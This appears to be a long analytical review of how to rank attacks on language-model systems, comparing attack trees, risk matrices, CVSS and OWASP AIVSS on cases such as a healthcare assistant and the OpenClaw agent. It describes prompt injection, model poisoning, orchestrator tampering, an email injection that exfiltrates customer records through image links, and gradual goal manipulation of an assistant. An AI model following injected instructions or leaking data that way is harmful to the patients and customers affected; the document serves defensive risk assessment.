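Language models can already draft attack trees quickly and cheaply. ThreatForest, which Leo and colleagues developed at Amazon Web Services, reads an application's source code, identifies threats and draws trees for them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, a run took an average of 9.2 minutes and cost $7.78. Across seven sample applications, it produced an average of 240 attack steps per application.

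A panel of language models gave ThreatForest's trees an average score of 0.64, where 0.5 meant acceptable and 0.75 meant good. The panel used the same family of models as ThreatForest, which could have inflated the scores, but a model from another family scored a sample of the results even higher. The scores measure how convincing the trees looked, and the researchers did not attack the applications to test whether the paths worked.

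When the same model did the whole job in a single call, the run cost $1.33 and produced only 87 steps, but its trees scored almost as well, at 0.59. ThreatForest's main advantage is therefore coverage, although the extra steps are useful only if an attacker could take them.

ThreatForest's probabilities are less convincing than its trees. To help estimate each step's chance of success, the program measures how closely the step matches entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The panel considered only 29% of the matches defensible, compared with 63% when the model chose the techniques itself in a single call. A team might keep the program's suggested paths but should replace its probabilities.

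The program also draws each threat's tree separately. Leo and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised account appears twice if it enables two attacks. The final report identifies some of these overlaps, but the team still has to merge the trees before it can work out the full value of protecting that account.

*GARAGE* is a harder test because the researchers knew which attacks had worked. They asked eight language models to reconstruct four real attacks on cars from descriptions of the vehicles, after removing those attacks from the reference material. Across 320 runs, three commercial models averaged 59 out of 100 for producing workable paths, and five models with downloadable weights averaged 39. Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged the results and was also the highest-scoring model, so its lead over the others is doubtful.

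The models usually identified how an attacker could get in (95%) and what the attacker could do to the vehicle (99%). They did much worse on the steps in between, covering only 15% of those in which the attacker runs code on the car's systems. These steps often depend on details of one manufacturer's software, which the models did not have access to. Newer models might infer more of these details but would still need the software to check them. This matters for ranking because a missing step may be the one that makes a path difficult. Repeated runs on the same car could also receive very different scores, because one early mistake made every later step count as a failure.

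A team can also use attack trees drawn from other people's experience to find branches it may have overlooked. *SynAT* (2026) uses a language model to help build such trees from security discussions on Stack Overflow and GitHub, and its public collection contains 1,354 of them. The team must still check whether its own system meets the preconditions for those attacks.

At less than $8 a run, a company could afford to redraft the assistant's trees every time it added a tool. Checking them would take longer. At one minute per step, a reviewer would need four hours to check 240 steps, and more time to find out whether anything was missing.

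## What happens when both methods are applied to the same AI system?

Two March 2026 papers by Nagaraja and Bahsi rank the attacks on the same design for a healthcare assistant. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* combines attack trees with a five-by-five risk matrix, while *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* scores the attack paths with CVSS. The matrix paper rates web interception as at least as likely to succeed as tampering with the model. The CVSS paper puts interception last and ranks model tampering and prompt injection equally.

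### The assistant and its attackers

The assistant is a representative design, not a product that a particular hospital uses. Patients and clinicians type questions into a web application. An orchestrator, an agent that coordinates the work, plans the tasks, fetches health records, calls outside services such as translators and medical knowledge bases, and prepares the prompts for a language model. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that the hospital may fine-tune the model, which makes poisoning possible.

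They consider three goals that an attacker might have: intervening in medical procedures, obtaining patients' health records, and stopping people from reaching those records. Each goal is the root of an attack tree. The tree for intervening in medical procedures has five branches:

- Prompt injection: the attacker types malicious instructions, or hides them in material from a translator or knowledge base.
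- Session faults: the assistant fails to keep conversations apart or to clear its memory, so an attacker can take over someone's session or plant false information in it.
- Orchestrator errors: the attacker adds tasks, misdirects them, or corrupts the memory that the tasks share.
- Model tampering: the attacker poisons the training data or replaces the model.
- Web interception: the attacker gets between the user and the web application and alters the messages.

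### The ranking from attack trees and a matrix

The matrix paper gives detailed scores only for intervening in medical procedures. Nagaraja and Bahsi first rate each path's likelihood from 1 to 5, according to how much knowledge of hospital work and how much technical skill it requires. Both factors concern difficulty, so their "likelihood" is mostly exploitability and leaves out whether anyone will try. Three of the ratings depend on whether the attacker is an insider:

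| Attack path | Hospital knowledge needed | Technical difficulty | Likelihood for an outsider | Likelihood for an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Low | Low | 4 | 4 |
| Session faults | Medium | Medium | 3 | 4 |
| Web interception | Low | Medium | 3 | 3 |
| Orchestrator errors | High | Medium to high | 2 | 3 |
| Model tampering | Medium | High | 2 | 3 |

For example, an outsider who wants to tamper with the model must break into the hospital's systems, whereas an engineer may already have permission to fine-tune it.

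Nagaraja and Bahsi then divide the goal into four harmful outcomes. For each outcome they look for the most feasible path in the tree, base the outcome's likelihood on it, rate the harm to patients from 1 to 5, and multiply:

| Outcome | What sets the likelihood | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | Prompt injection | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | Prompt injection | 4 | 4 | 16 |
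| Unauthorised procedures | Prompt injection combined with orchestrator errors | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Mixed-up patient context | Session faults | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Misdiagnosis ranks first because a missed stroke or sepsis could kill the patient. Corrupted medication advice is just as easy to cause, for instance by telling the model to ignore an allergy, but its harm rating is one level lower. Mixed-up context, where details from one patient's session affect another patient's care, is considered less serious because staff can often find and reverse the mistake.

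This is a hybrid of the two methods, since the trees provide the likelihoods and the matrix provides the final ranking. The paper therefore can't show how a matrix alone would have ranked the four outcomes.

Multiplying ordinal ratings doesn't distort the ranking here, because each outcome in the table is at least as high on both ratings as the one below it, and higher on at least one. Adding the ratings, or renumbering the levels without changing their sequence, would give the same order. The ranking still depends on the ratings themselves, two of which are close calls.

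The first close call is the likelihood of unauthorised procedures. Prompt injection alone has a likelihood of 4, which would give a score of 16 and a tie with corrupted medication advice. Nagaraja and Bahsi chose 3 because the attacker usually also needs a weakness in the orchestrator, such as a way to skip an approval step. If both are necessary, the harder one should set the likelihood. For an outsider, that likelihood would be 2, which would reduce the score to 8 and put unauthorised procedures last. The second is the likelihood of mixed-up context. Using the insider rating of 4 for session faults would raise its score from 9 to 12.

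The path ratings also show that a single defence might achieve little. Even if the hospital blocked prompt injection completely, an attacker could still try to cause a misdiagnosis through session faults or web interception, each with a likelihood of 3 for an outsider. If those ratings apply to misdiagnosis too, its score would fall only from 20 to 15, and it would still rank first. Nagaraja and Bahsi mention that other paths could become the main risk when one is blocked, but they leave defences to later work.

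### The ranking from CVSS

In the CVSS paper, Nagaraja and Bahsi score the same branches from borrowed vulnerability records, taking the maximum score among alternative steps and the minimum among required ones. The table compares the results with the matrix paper's likelihoods:

| Branch | Likelihood in the matrix paper | CVSS exploitability | Overall CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
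| Session faults | 3 to 4 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Web interception | 3 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Orchestrator errors | 2 to 3 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Model tampering | 2 to 3 | 3.89 | 7.5 |

The matrix paper's final scores rank outcomes, while the CVSS scores rank ways of attacking, so the fairest comparison is between the likelihoods and the exploitability scores, which both mostly describe difficulty. Four of the five branches have the same CVSS exploitability score, and interception scores below them. This roughly agrees with the likelihoods for prompt injection and session faults, which are at least as high as the likelihood for interception. It contradicts the ratings for an outsider, who would find interception easier than orchestrator errors or model tampering.

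Neither paper compares its ranking with real attacks, so the disagreement does not show which ranking is better. It is not unusual for two methods to score the same threats differently. When Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) scored a long list of threats to language-model systems in *LLM in the Middle*, six were critical under the OWASP methodology and none under CVSS.

### Why the rankings differ

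Much of the difference comes from the borrowed vulnerability records. For web interception, Nagaraja and Bahsi use a flaw in an Android app for managing solar-power equipment. According to the app's maker, Sungrow (2024), the app ignored errors when it checked a server's certificate, so an attacker could impersonate the server and read or change the messages. Sungrow rated the attack's complexity as high. If it had rated the complexity as low, interception would score 3.89 instead of 2.22, and all five branches would tie.

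Sungrow's rating doesn't determine how to score interception for a hospital's web application, because it describes a different product, an app that ignores certificate errors. A browser that checks certificates properly should be harder to deceive. The score for interception might therefore need to be even lower, or higher if the hospital's network makes it easy for an attacker to get between the browser and the server.

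For model tampering, one of the borrowed records is the CVE Program's *MLflow Arbitrary File Write* (2023). It describes a flaw in MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning models, that lets an attacker overwrite any file on the server without logging in. An attack this easy gets the maximum exploitability score, 3.89. Tampering scores only 2 in the matrix paper because the paper assumes that an outsider must first break into the hospital's infrastructure.

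A borrowed score shows how easy an attack would be if the assistant had the same flaw, but not whether the assistant has it. This matters more for tampering than for prompt injection, because a hospital can avoid the MLflow flaw by not using MLflow or by keeping outsiders away from the server, while any assistant that reads untrusted text is exposed to prompt injection to some extent. Treating both flaws as present makes tampering look as easy as prompt injection.

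CVSS also has no separate factor for knowledge of hospital work. An attacker who wants to alter the orchestrator's tasks may need to know the order in which clinicians request tests, read the results and prescribe drugs. Orchestrator errors have a low likelihood in the matrix paper partly because of this need. In the CVSS paper, weak authentication makes the orchestrator branch easy to attack, and the branch ties for first place.

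The maximum rule then makes ties more likely. Prompt injection has five alternative preconditions, with scores from 2.07 for a stolen access key to 3.89 for taking over a user's computer, and only the highest score counts. Session faults and orchestrator errors each have three preconditions and several ways to carry out the attack, so one easy option at each stage is enough for the maximum score. Web interception has a single step and no alternatives. It is also one of the five preconditions for prompt injection, but its score of 2.22 doesn't affect that branch's score.

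The rule may be wrong for model tampering. The paper lists two preconditions, access to the model's files and a lack of integrity checks, and describes them as enabling the attack together. If the attacker needs both, the harder one should set the score. The record for missing integrity checks, OSV's *CVE-2025-59334* (2025), concerns a file-delivery tool and rates the attack as needing a user's help, which gives it an exploitability of 2.84. Using that value for tampering would give it an overall score of 6.5, and it would no longer tie with prompt injection.

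The third cause is that the CVSS paper gives each goal a single impact value. The matrix paper gives misdiagnosis an impact of 5 and mixed-up patient context an impact of 3. In the CVSS paper, every branch that leads to intervening in medical procedures has the same impact, a high loss of integrity, which contributes 3.60 points. Leaking health records counts as a high loss of confidentiality and blocking access to them as a high loss of availability, and each also contributes 3.60 points. Impact is therefore the same across the five branches and the three goals, so the ranking depends entirely on exploitability.

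### Thirteen branches with the same score

In the CVSS paper, 13 of the 15 branches across the three goals score 7.5. The exceptions are web interception and prompt flooding. In prompt flooding, the attacker overloads the assistant with requests. It scores 6.5, but the borrowed record had no official CVSS 3.1 score, so Nagaraja and Bahsi worked out the factors themselves.

The 15 branches make 105 pairs, of which 78 are ties. This looks like range compression, which critics consider a fault of matrices. The ties would be justified if the 13 tied attacks were equally risky, but Nagaraja and Bahsi do not believe this. They write that version 3.1 cannot represent some behaviours of language-model services, such as agents that call one another in endless loops, and that the approximations compress different kinds of attack into similar scores.

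They reply that the clustering follows from deliberate choices. They studied systems that attackers can reach over a network, assumed no defences were in place, and picked goals that would all cause serious harm. High scores are to be expected from such a selection. They also argue that the trees provide detail that the scores lack. For example, prompt injection and orchestrator errors both score 7.5, but the tree for prompt injection points to users' computers and weak guardrails, while the tree for orchestrator errors points to missing checks inside the orchestrator. In their view, the change in a score after a team adds defences matters more than the score itself.

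The reply is reasonable for a team that has already decided which branch to work on, but it doesn't help a team that can work on only one of the 13 choose which. The scores after treatment don't separate the branches much either. Nagaraja and Bahsi published detailed treatment results for prompt injection and orchestrator errors. Both scores start at 3.89, fall to 2.84 when the hospital strengthens only the main preconditions, and fall to 1.62 when it strengthens them all. They differ only when the hospital protects just the final attack step, which reduces prompt injection to 2.22 and orchestrator errors to 1.62.

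### What the defences do to the scores

The treatment results for prompt injection show how the scores respond to controls. The hospital can make it harder to gain control of what reaches the model, which means strengthening the preconditions, or it can add guardrails against the injected text itself. The path's exploitability is the lower of the two middle columns:

| Controls | Easiest precondition | Injection itself | Path exploitability | Overall score | Cost level |
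|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| Strengthen one precondition | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Strengthen all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2 to 3 |
| Guardrails only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1 to 3 |
| Strengthen all five and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2 to 4 |

In the second row, the hospital accepts sessions only from approved devices. This makes a hijacked computer much less useful to the attacker, but a stolen account or a malicious user still provides a way in at 2.84. The third row adds stronger logins, tighter permissions for staff and access keys, and better protection against interception. The guardrails in the fourth row convert text to a standard form, mark where outside data begins and ends, and block common tricks for overriding instructions.

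Adding human approval does not change the score in the last row, because the preconditions already limit the path to 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as an advantage, since it helps a team avoid buying two controls where one is enough. They still recommend approval as a last safeguard for high-impact medical actions, but the minimum rule cannot represent that benefit. If the two stages were independent and their scores were real probabilities, making either stage harder would always lower the product.

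The costs are rough ordinal levels. Level 1 is a small change by one engineer, and level 4 is a programme across the organisation with lasting effects on staff. Nagaraja and Bahsi set out to find which controls reduce exploitability most per unit of cost, but ordinal levels don't allow that calculation. Strengthening all five preconditions is rated "2 to 3" and strengthening one is rated 3, even though the larger package includes the device controls from the smaller one and adds several more. The range describes the cost of individual controls, not their combined cost.

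A more serious limitation is that Nagaraja and Bahsi assigned the controls' effects rather than measuring them. For example, they decided that guardrails raise the complexity of an injection from low to high. In CVSS this always reduces exploitability by 43%, from 3.89 to 2.22. A guardrail that stopped nine injections in ten would get the same reduction as one that stopped two in ten, if the assessor rated the complexity as high in both cases. Because there are only two levels of complexity, a second guardrail can't lower the score further unless it changes another factor.

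Some effects also fit CVSS awkwardly. Nagaraja and Bahsi represent better certificate checks by raising the privileges an interceptor needs from none to those of an ordinary user. The attacker would actually need control of a trusted certificate, which has little to do with user accounts. The table is therefore useful for seeing which stage of a path limits the attacker, but it is not evidence that these controls would reduce successful attacks by any particular amount.

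*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), a similar study of a different agent, shows why one control may leave a score unchanged. It combines attack trees with a three-by-three matrix to assess OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, send messages and browse the web. In its hypothetical scenario, a software developer uses OpenClaw to answer customers' emails and query a booking database. A malicious customer sends an email with hidden instructions to extract other customers' records. To succeed, the attacker must both manipulate the model and get the data out.

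With no special protection, the risk score was 9, the maximum. The researchers then considered running the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access. This blocked one way of sending the data out, but the score stayed at 9 because two others remained. The email tool runs outside the sandbox, and the agent could also put the data in the web address of an image, which the developer's messaging app would fetch automatically. Reducing the score to 3 required two more controls, a list of permitted email recipients and a filter for suspicious links. The injection remained just as likely to succeed, because reading customers' emails is part of the agent's job.

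This analysis is more informative than a matrix score alone because the tree shows which exits remain open. But it shares some weaknesses with the healthcare papers. Eight of OpenClaw's nine harmful outcomes are rated high impact, so impact again does little to distinguish them. Van hamme and colleagues also acknowledge that the likelihoods are based on expert judgement and that their scoring may underestimate the risk when several moderately difficult paths interact.

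### When an extra way in lowers the score

The adjustment for difficult preconditions in Nagaraja and Bahsi's CVSS paper can produce a wrong result. They rate an attack's complexity as high when at least half of its alternative preconditions have high complexity.

They do not test what happens when an attacker gains an option, but their formulas make it easy to calculate. Suppose an attack has one precondition, which is as easy as possible, and the attack that follows is equally easy. Now suppose the team discovers a second, harder way to prepare the same attack:

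| | One easy way in | One easy and one hard way in |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the easiest way in | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Complexity of the ways in | Low | Low and high, a tie |
| Complexity assigned to the attack | Low | High |
| Exploitability of the attack | 3.89 | 2.22 |
| Exploitability of the path | 3.89 | 2.22 |
| Overall score, with the same impact as before | 7.5 | 5.9 |

The attacker can ignore the new option and do what worked before, so the path cannot have become harder, yet its score falls from 3.89 to 2.22. If the team then blocked the new, harder option, the score would return to 3.89, and a useful repair would appear to have increased the risk.

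Nagaraja and Bahsi call the treatment of ties "conservative". A conservative assumption in security normally errs towards overestimating risk, but this one errs towards underestimating it. One of their examples has the same problem. It starts with two easy preconditions and makes one harder, which creates a tie and lowers the score of the attack that follows. They explain that a more difficult foothold usually leaves the attacker in a less favourable position. That may be true for an attacker who takes the harder route, but the other route is still as easy as before.

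A few more preconditions would produce this error in the published trees. Session faults have three preconditions, two with low complexity and one with high. Adding one high-complexity precondition would create a tie and reduce the branch's score from 3.89 to 2.22, moving it from joint first to joint last. Prompt injection has four low-complexity preconditions and one high, so adding three high-complexity ones would have the same effect. A team that searched more thoroughly for ways to attack its system could therefore end up with lower scores.

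The repair is to score each way in together with the attack it makes possible before choosing the easiest combination. In the example, the easy route would score 3.89 and the hard route 2.22, so the path would keep its score of 3.89. Adding an option could then raise the score but never lower it. The repair changes none of the five path scores in the prompt-injection treatment table, so the original rule did not distort those results. That rule could still mislead a team that reuses the method on a tree with a different mix of easy and difficult preconditions.

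## Can existing scores tell AI attacks apart, and do assessors agree on them?

Existing scores separate AI attacks only coarsely, and assessors can disagree about a single attack by more than the gap between different attacks' final scores. The most detailed evidence comes from *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, in which Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) used four schemes to score 56 published attacks on language models. They concluded that the schemes are inadequate because the ratings vary too little. Their data contain many ties, but the ratings are similar partly because of the attacks they chose and because their raters were language models.

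### Fifty-six attacks and four schemes

The attacks belong to seven types, with eight of each. Two of the types are jailbreaks, which get a model to break its own restrictions. In a white-box jailbreak the attacker can see the model's internals, and in a black-box one only its answers. The other types are prompt injection, evasion, poisoning, data extraction and membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. (The paper's name for the extraction type is "model extraction", but the eight examples recover training data or prompts and do not copy the model.)

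The four schemes are CVSS, the OWASP Risk Rating Methodology, DREAD and SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization). DREAD, which originated at Microsoft, averages ratings from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. SSVC produces an urgency level instead of a number. The assessor answers a few questions, such as whether an attacker could automate the attack, and a decision tree turns the answers into one of four levels: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate.

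Mansour Bahar and Wazan thought that scoring 56 attacks four times by hand could take months or years. They therefore gave the work to GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, averaged the three models' ratings for each factor, and checked the models' reasoning themselves. The 56 attacks ended up at these levels:

| Scheme | Levels | Pairs of attacks at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD | 34 high, 22 medium | 51% |
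| CVSS | 2 critical, 32 high, 22 medium | 47% |
| OWASP Risk Rating | 14 critical, 29 high, 13 medium | 37% |
| SSVC | 47 immediate, 8 scheduled, 1 defer | 72% |

The three numerical schemes rated no attack low. SSVC is the least helpful here because it marks 47 attacks for immediate fixing, which gives little guidance to a team that can fix only a few.

The OWASP method rates many more threats critical than CVSS does, as it also did for the threats that Moia and colleagues compiled from a review of 198 papers. The two schemes could still put threats in the same order, because they define "critical" differently. OWASP rates a threat critical when likelihood and impact both reach 6, whereas CVSS requires a total score of at least 9.

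The order does change in the data from Mansour Bahar and Wazan, however. The table gives the median score for each type of attack. (The OWASP column is likelihood times impact, divided by ten.)

| Attack type | DREAD | CVSS | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreak | 7.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Black-box jailbreak | 7.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Prompt injection | 7.2 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Evasion | 7.1 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
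| Data extraction | 6.9 | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| Membership inference | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Poisoning | 7.4 | 7.5 | 4.1 |

Membership inference ranks first under CVSS and last under DREAD. Prompt injection ranks second under OWASP and second to last under CVSS. The DREAD medians differ by only 0.7 points, so a small change in a few ratings could reorder the whole DREAD ranking.

### How much each factor varies

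For DREAD and OWASP, Mansour Bahar and Wazan measured the spread of each factor with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They calculated it separately for each type of attack. The ranges below run from the type with the least variation to the type with the most:

| Scheme | Variation in each factor |
|---|---|
| DREAD | Damage 5–13%; reproducibility 7–21%; exploitability 9–14%; affected users 7–12%; discoverability 6–13% |
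| OWASP: attackers | Skill 7–14%; motive 4–8%; opportunity 0–13%; size of group 7–15% |
| OWASP: vulnerability | Ease of discovery 5–15%; ease of exploit 6–9%; awareness 7–12%; detection 7–15% |
| OWASP: technical impact | Confidentiality 6–50%; integrity 6–56%; availability 0–83% |
| OWASP: business impact | Financial damage 0–12%; reputation 6–10%; non-compliance 5–22%; privacy 7–21% |

Most factors have a coefficient of variation below 15%, which is the main evidence for the paper's conclusion. The highest figures are misleading because the coefficient grows as the mean approaches zero. Ratings of 1, 2 and 3 are as spread out as ratings of 7, 8 and 9, but their coefficient is 41% rather than 10%. The 83% for availability describes evasion attacks, whose ratings were all 0 or 1 out of 10. Some of the published figures also contain errors. The evasion ratings give 58%, not 83%, and the ratings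 behind the 21% for reproducibility give 15%.

CVSS and SSVC use categories, so Mansour Bahar and Wazan measured their spread with entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

*p* is the share of attacks that get each rating. The entropy is 0 if all eight attacks of a type get the same rating, 0.54 if seven get one rating and the eighth gets another, and 1 if they split evenly between two ratings.

For the eight poisoning attacks, the CVSS factors have these entropies:

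| Factor | Entropy | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges required | 1.00 | 4 none, 4 low |
| Scope (whether other systems are affected) | 0.95 | 5 yes, 3 no |
| Attack complexity | 0.81 | 6 high, 2 low |
| Attack vector | 0.54 | 7 network, 1 local |
| User interaction | 0 | 8 none |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability | 0 each | All 8 the same on each |

The four factors that vary are enough to spread the poisoning attacks' scores from 5.3 (medium) to 9.3 (critical). Across all 56 attacks, CVSS gives 13 different scores, and only 11% of pairs of attacks have the same score. A scheme can therefore tell attacks apart even if most of its factors hardly vary.

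Entropy can also make a scheme look more informative than it is. Four SSVC factors each have an entropy of 0.54 for poisoning, but all four make the same distinction, between an attack that plants malicious documents for a model to retrieve and the other poisoning attacks.

### Where the sameness comes from

Some of the low variation comes from the choice of attacks. All 56 score as harmless to availability under CVSS, but the sample contains no flooding attacks, which would affect availability most. Nearly all the attacks have a working demonstration, which is unsurprising because they come from research papers. Both factors could still be useful to a team with a more varied list of threats.

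Measuring variation within each type also makes some useful factors look worthless. All eight extraction attacks have a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity, while all eight evasion attacks have the reverse. Neither factor varies within either type, so both score zero, even though they distinguish extraction from evasion. A company deciding whether to work on prompt injection, poisoning or theft needs to know how the types differ more than how attacks of the same type differ.

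The schemes themselves cause some of the ties. CVSS has only two levels of complexity, and most SSVC questions have two or three possible answers. Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest adding levels, accounting for the target model, and using measured success rates, including those for repeated attempts. Success rates would add information, but extra levels might only add noise, because random scores would also have plenty of variation.

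Variation in scores is therefore the wrong test of a scoring scheme unless independent measurements show how much the attacks differ. Two attacks that succeed equally often, cost the same and do the same harm should get the same score. The study has no such measurements, so it cannot distinguish justified ties from errors.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan also use OWASP's skill factor backwards. They rate the expertise an attack needs, so harder attacks get higher likelihood scores. Seven of the eight poisoning attacks are critical under their version of the method. Reversing the skill ratings would lower three of them to high.

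### Three raters, three answers

The appendix lists each model's ratings separately, and for many attacks they are far apart. The table shows the CVSS scores for the white-box jailbreaks:

| Attack | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 | Perplexity AI | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
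| 6 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 8.2 |

The highest and lowest scores for the same attack differ by 2.05 points on average, while the published scores for all eight attacks span only 1.6 points. The choice of rater therefore affects the score more than the choice of attack. The three models agreed on the severity level for only three of the 16 white-box and black-box jailbreaks. For two attacks, one model rated the severity critical, another high and the third medium.

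Each model also had its own scoring pattern. Perplexity AI gave 11 of the 16 jailbreaks a score of 5.9 and the other five a score of 7.5. Llama gave seven of the eight white-box attacks a score of 7.4. If a rater uses only one or two scores, the results will vary little under any scoring scheme.

The assessors also disagreed under the other schemes. Under the OWASP method, GPT-4o rated white-box attack 2, which uses images to jailbreak a model, as critical, while Perplexity AI rated it medium and Llama rated it low. Under SSVC, the models' recommendations for attack 4 were split between fixing it immediately, scheduling the fix and deferring it. DREAD produced smaller gaps between assessors, about one point on average across the 16 jailbreaks, but its final scores for the attacks are also close together.

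Averaging hid these disagreements and sometimes produced ratings that no model gave. For attack 1, GPT-4o rated the loss of confidentiality as high and the other two models rated it as none, but the published rating is low. Taking the majority answer for each factor would have given a score of 6.8 (medium) instead of 7.5 (high). For attacks 5 and 6, the published score of 8.5 is higher than all three models' scores, because the averaged factors form a combination that no model gave.

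The same model could also give conflicting scores for the same attacks. Perplexity AI found no loss of confidentiality in any white-box jailbreak under CVSS, but rated the loss between 5 and 8 out of 10 under the OWASP method. Mansour Bahar and Wazan acknowledge that separate conversations about identical attacks can produce inconsistent results.

One attack appears under both data extraction and membership inference, which allows a small test of consistency. Its result is the same both times under DREAD, CVSS and SSVC. But under OWASP, small changes in five of the 15 ratings move it from high to critical.

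### What human review changed

Some disagreements came from misunderstandings that a reviewer could correct. Llama rated the black-box jailbreaks as needing user interaction because the attacker has to type something, but in CVSS that factor refers to someone other than the attacker. GPT-4o first rated discoverability by how well researchers knew an attack, then lowered its rating for attack 1 from 8 to 5 after an explanation. People could make the same mistakes, so a team should agree on definitions before scoring.

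Mansour Bahar and Wazan also intervened in ways that make the results harder to interpret. When GPT-4o gave the first two white-box attacks identical OWASP ratings, they asked for distinct ones, and the model changed three ratings by one point each. These changes added variation but no evidence that the attacks differed. They also asked GPT-4o whether the attacks affected integrity, "given that they involve manipulation of gradients and embeddings". This wording suggests the answer, so later agreement between the models is not fully independent.

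Mansour Bahar and Wazan also tested the models on nine software vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2019 that already had official ratings. The models reproduced every CVSS factor for seven of the nine, but every SSVC answer for only one. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments. That could explain two cases in which the models rated a vulnerability as no longer exploited, but not most of the other differences, which concern how much control or value an attacker gains.

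Even the good CVSS result is weak evidence that the models can score new attacks. The official ratings had been public for years, so they may have been in the models' training data. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might apply the definitions more consistently.

The gaps between these models do not measure how far human security teams disagree. Studies of human experts are more favourable to scoring, but they do not measure this disagreement either. Mell and colleagues found that CVSS scores closely match the combined judgement of 12 experts, but a combined judgement can be stable even if the individuals differ. Bitton and colleagues' eight experts agreed well, but they were weighing general attributes of attacks. A security team also has to agree on the facts about its own system.

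### A scoring system for AI agents

OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which adjusts a CVSS score for what an AI agent can do. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. The security company Spektion still listed that version in mid-2026.

The idea is that an agent's abilities magnify an ordinary flaw. An attacker who tricks a passive reporting tool into running a database command may obtain some data. An agent with the same flaw might also interpret the data and email it to a competitor. The assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 score, which records harm to connected systems separately, and then rates the agent on ten factors. Each gets 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column gives plausible ratings for the company assistant:

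| Factor | What earns a full point | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live systems without human approval | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly control its actions | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies widely, with weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
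| Persistence | Memory lasts across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can take on different roles while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works in complex groups of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0 |

The sum is 5. The formula is:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 with weak or no defences, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones. Suppose indirect prompt injection against the assistant has a CVSS score of 6.9, a demonstration exists and there are no defences:

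6.9 + 3.1 × 0.5 × 0.97 ≈ 8.4

The agent's abilities raise the threat from medium to high.

This formula pushes scores together. The ten factors close part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so low scores rise more than high ones. OWASP works through ten example scenarios, whose CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4. Their AIVSS scores run only from 7.1 to 10:

| Scenario | CVSS | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
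| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Exploiting the agent that coordinates others | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 8.9 |
| Interaction with critical systems | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Untraceable actions | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 7.1 |

OWASP warns assessors not to average AIVSS scores and to treat scores in the same severity band as equal. Under that rule, AIVSS separates the ten examples less well than CVSS alone. CVSS rates three critical, three high, three medium and one low, so nine of the 45 pairs tie. AIVSS rates seven critical and three high, so 24 pairs tie.

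The order barely changes either. Only one pair in the examples swaps places, with cascading failures overtaking identity impersonation, and both are critical. OWASP nevertheless writes that its adjustment can "significantly reshuffle" a CVSS ranking. The table lists the scenarios by how severe OWASP's experts judged the general risks they illustrate, from most to least. The CVSS scores match that order for 35 of the 45 pairs and the AIVSS scores for 36. The comparison is rough because each scenario is only one instance of a broad risk, but it gives little reason to think that AIVSS ranks better.

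The examples show how to apply the formula but do not test it against incidents or measured attacks. OWASP describes the 0.67 limit on mitigation as provisional and plans to adjust it using organisations' experience. Until then, a company can use the ten factors as a checklist of what makes an agent dangerous, but should be cautious about using the total to set priorities.

AIVSS also adds factors that assessors can score differently. In the goal-manipulation example, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's aims through conversation. OWASP gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because it updates its own goal. Half a point seems closer to the published definitions, which require the ability to change tools or control flow, or to write and run code, for a full point. Half a point would lower the score from 7.1 to 6.7 and the threat from high to medium.

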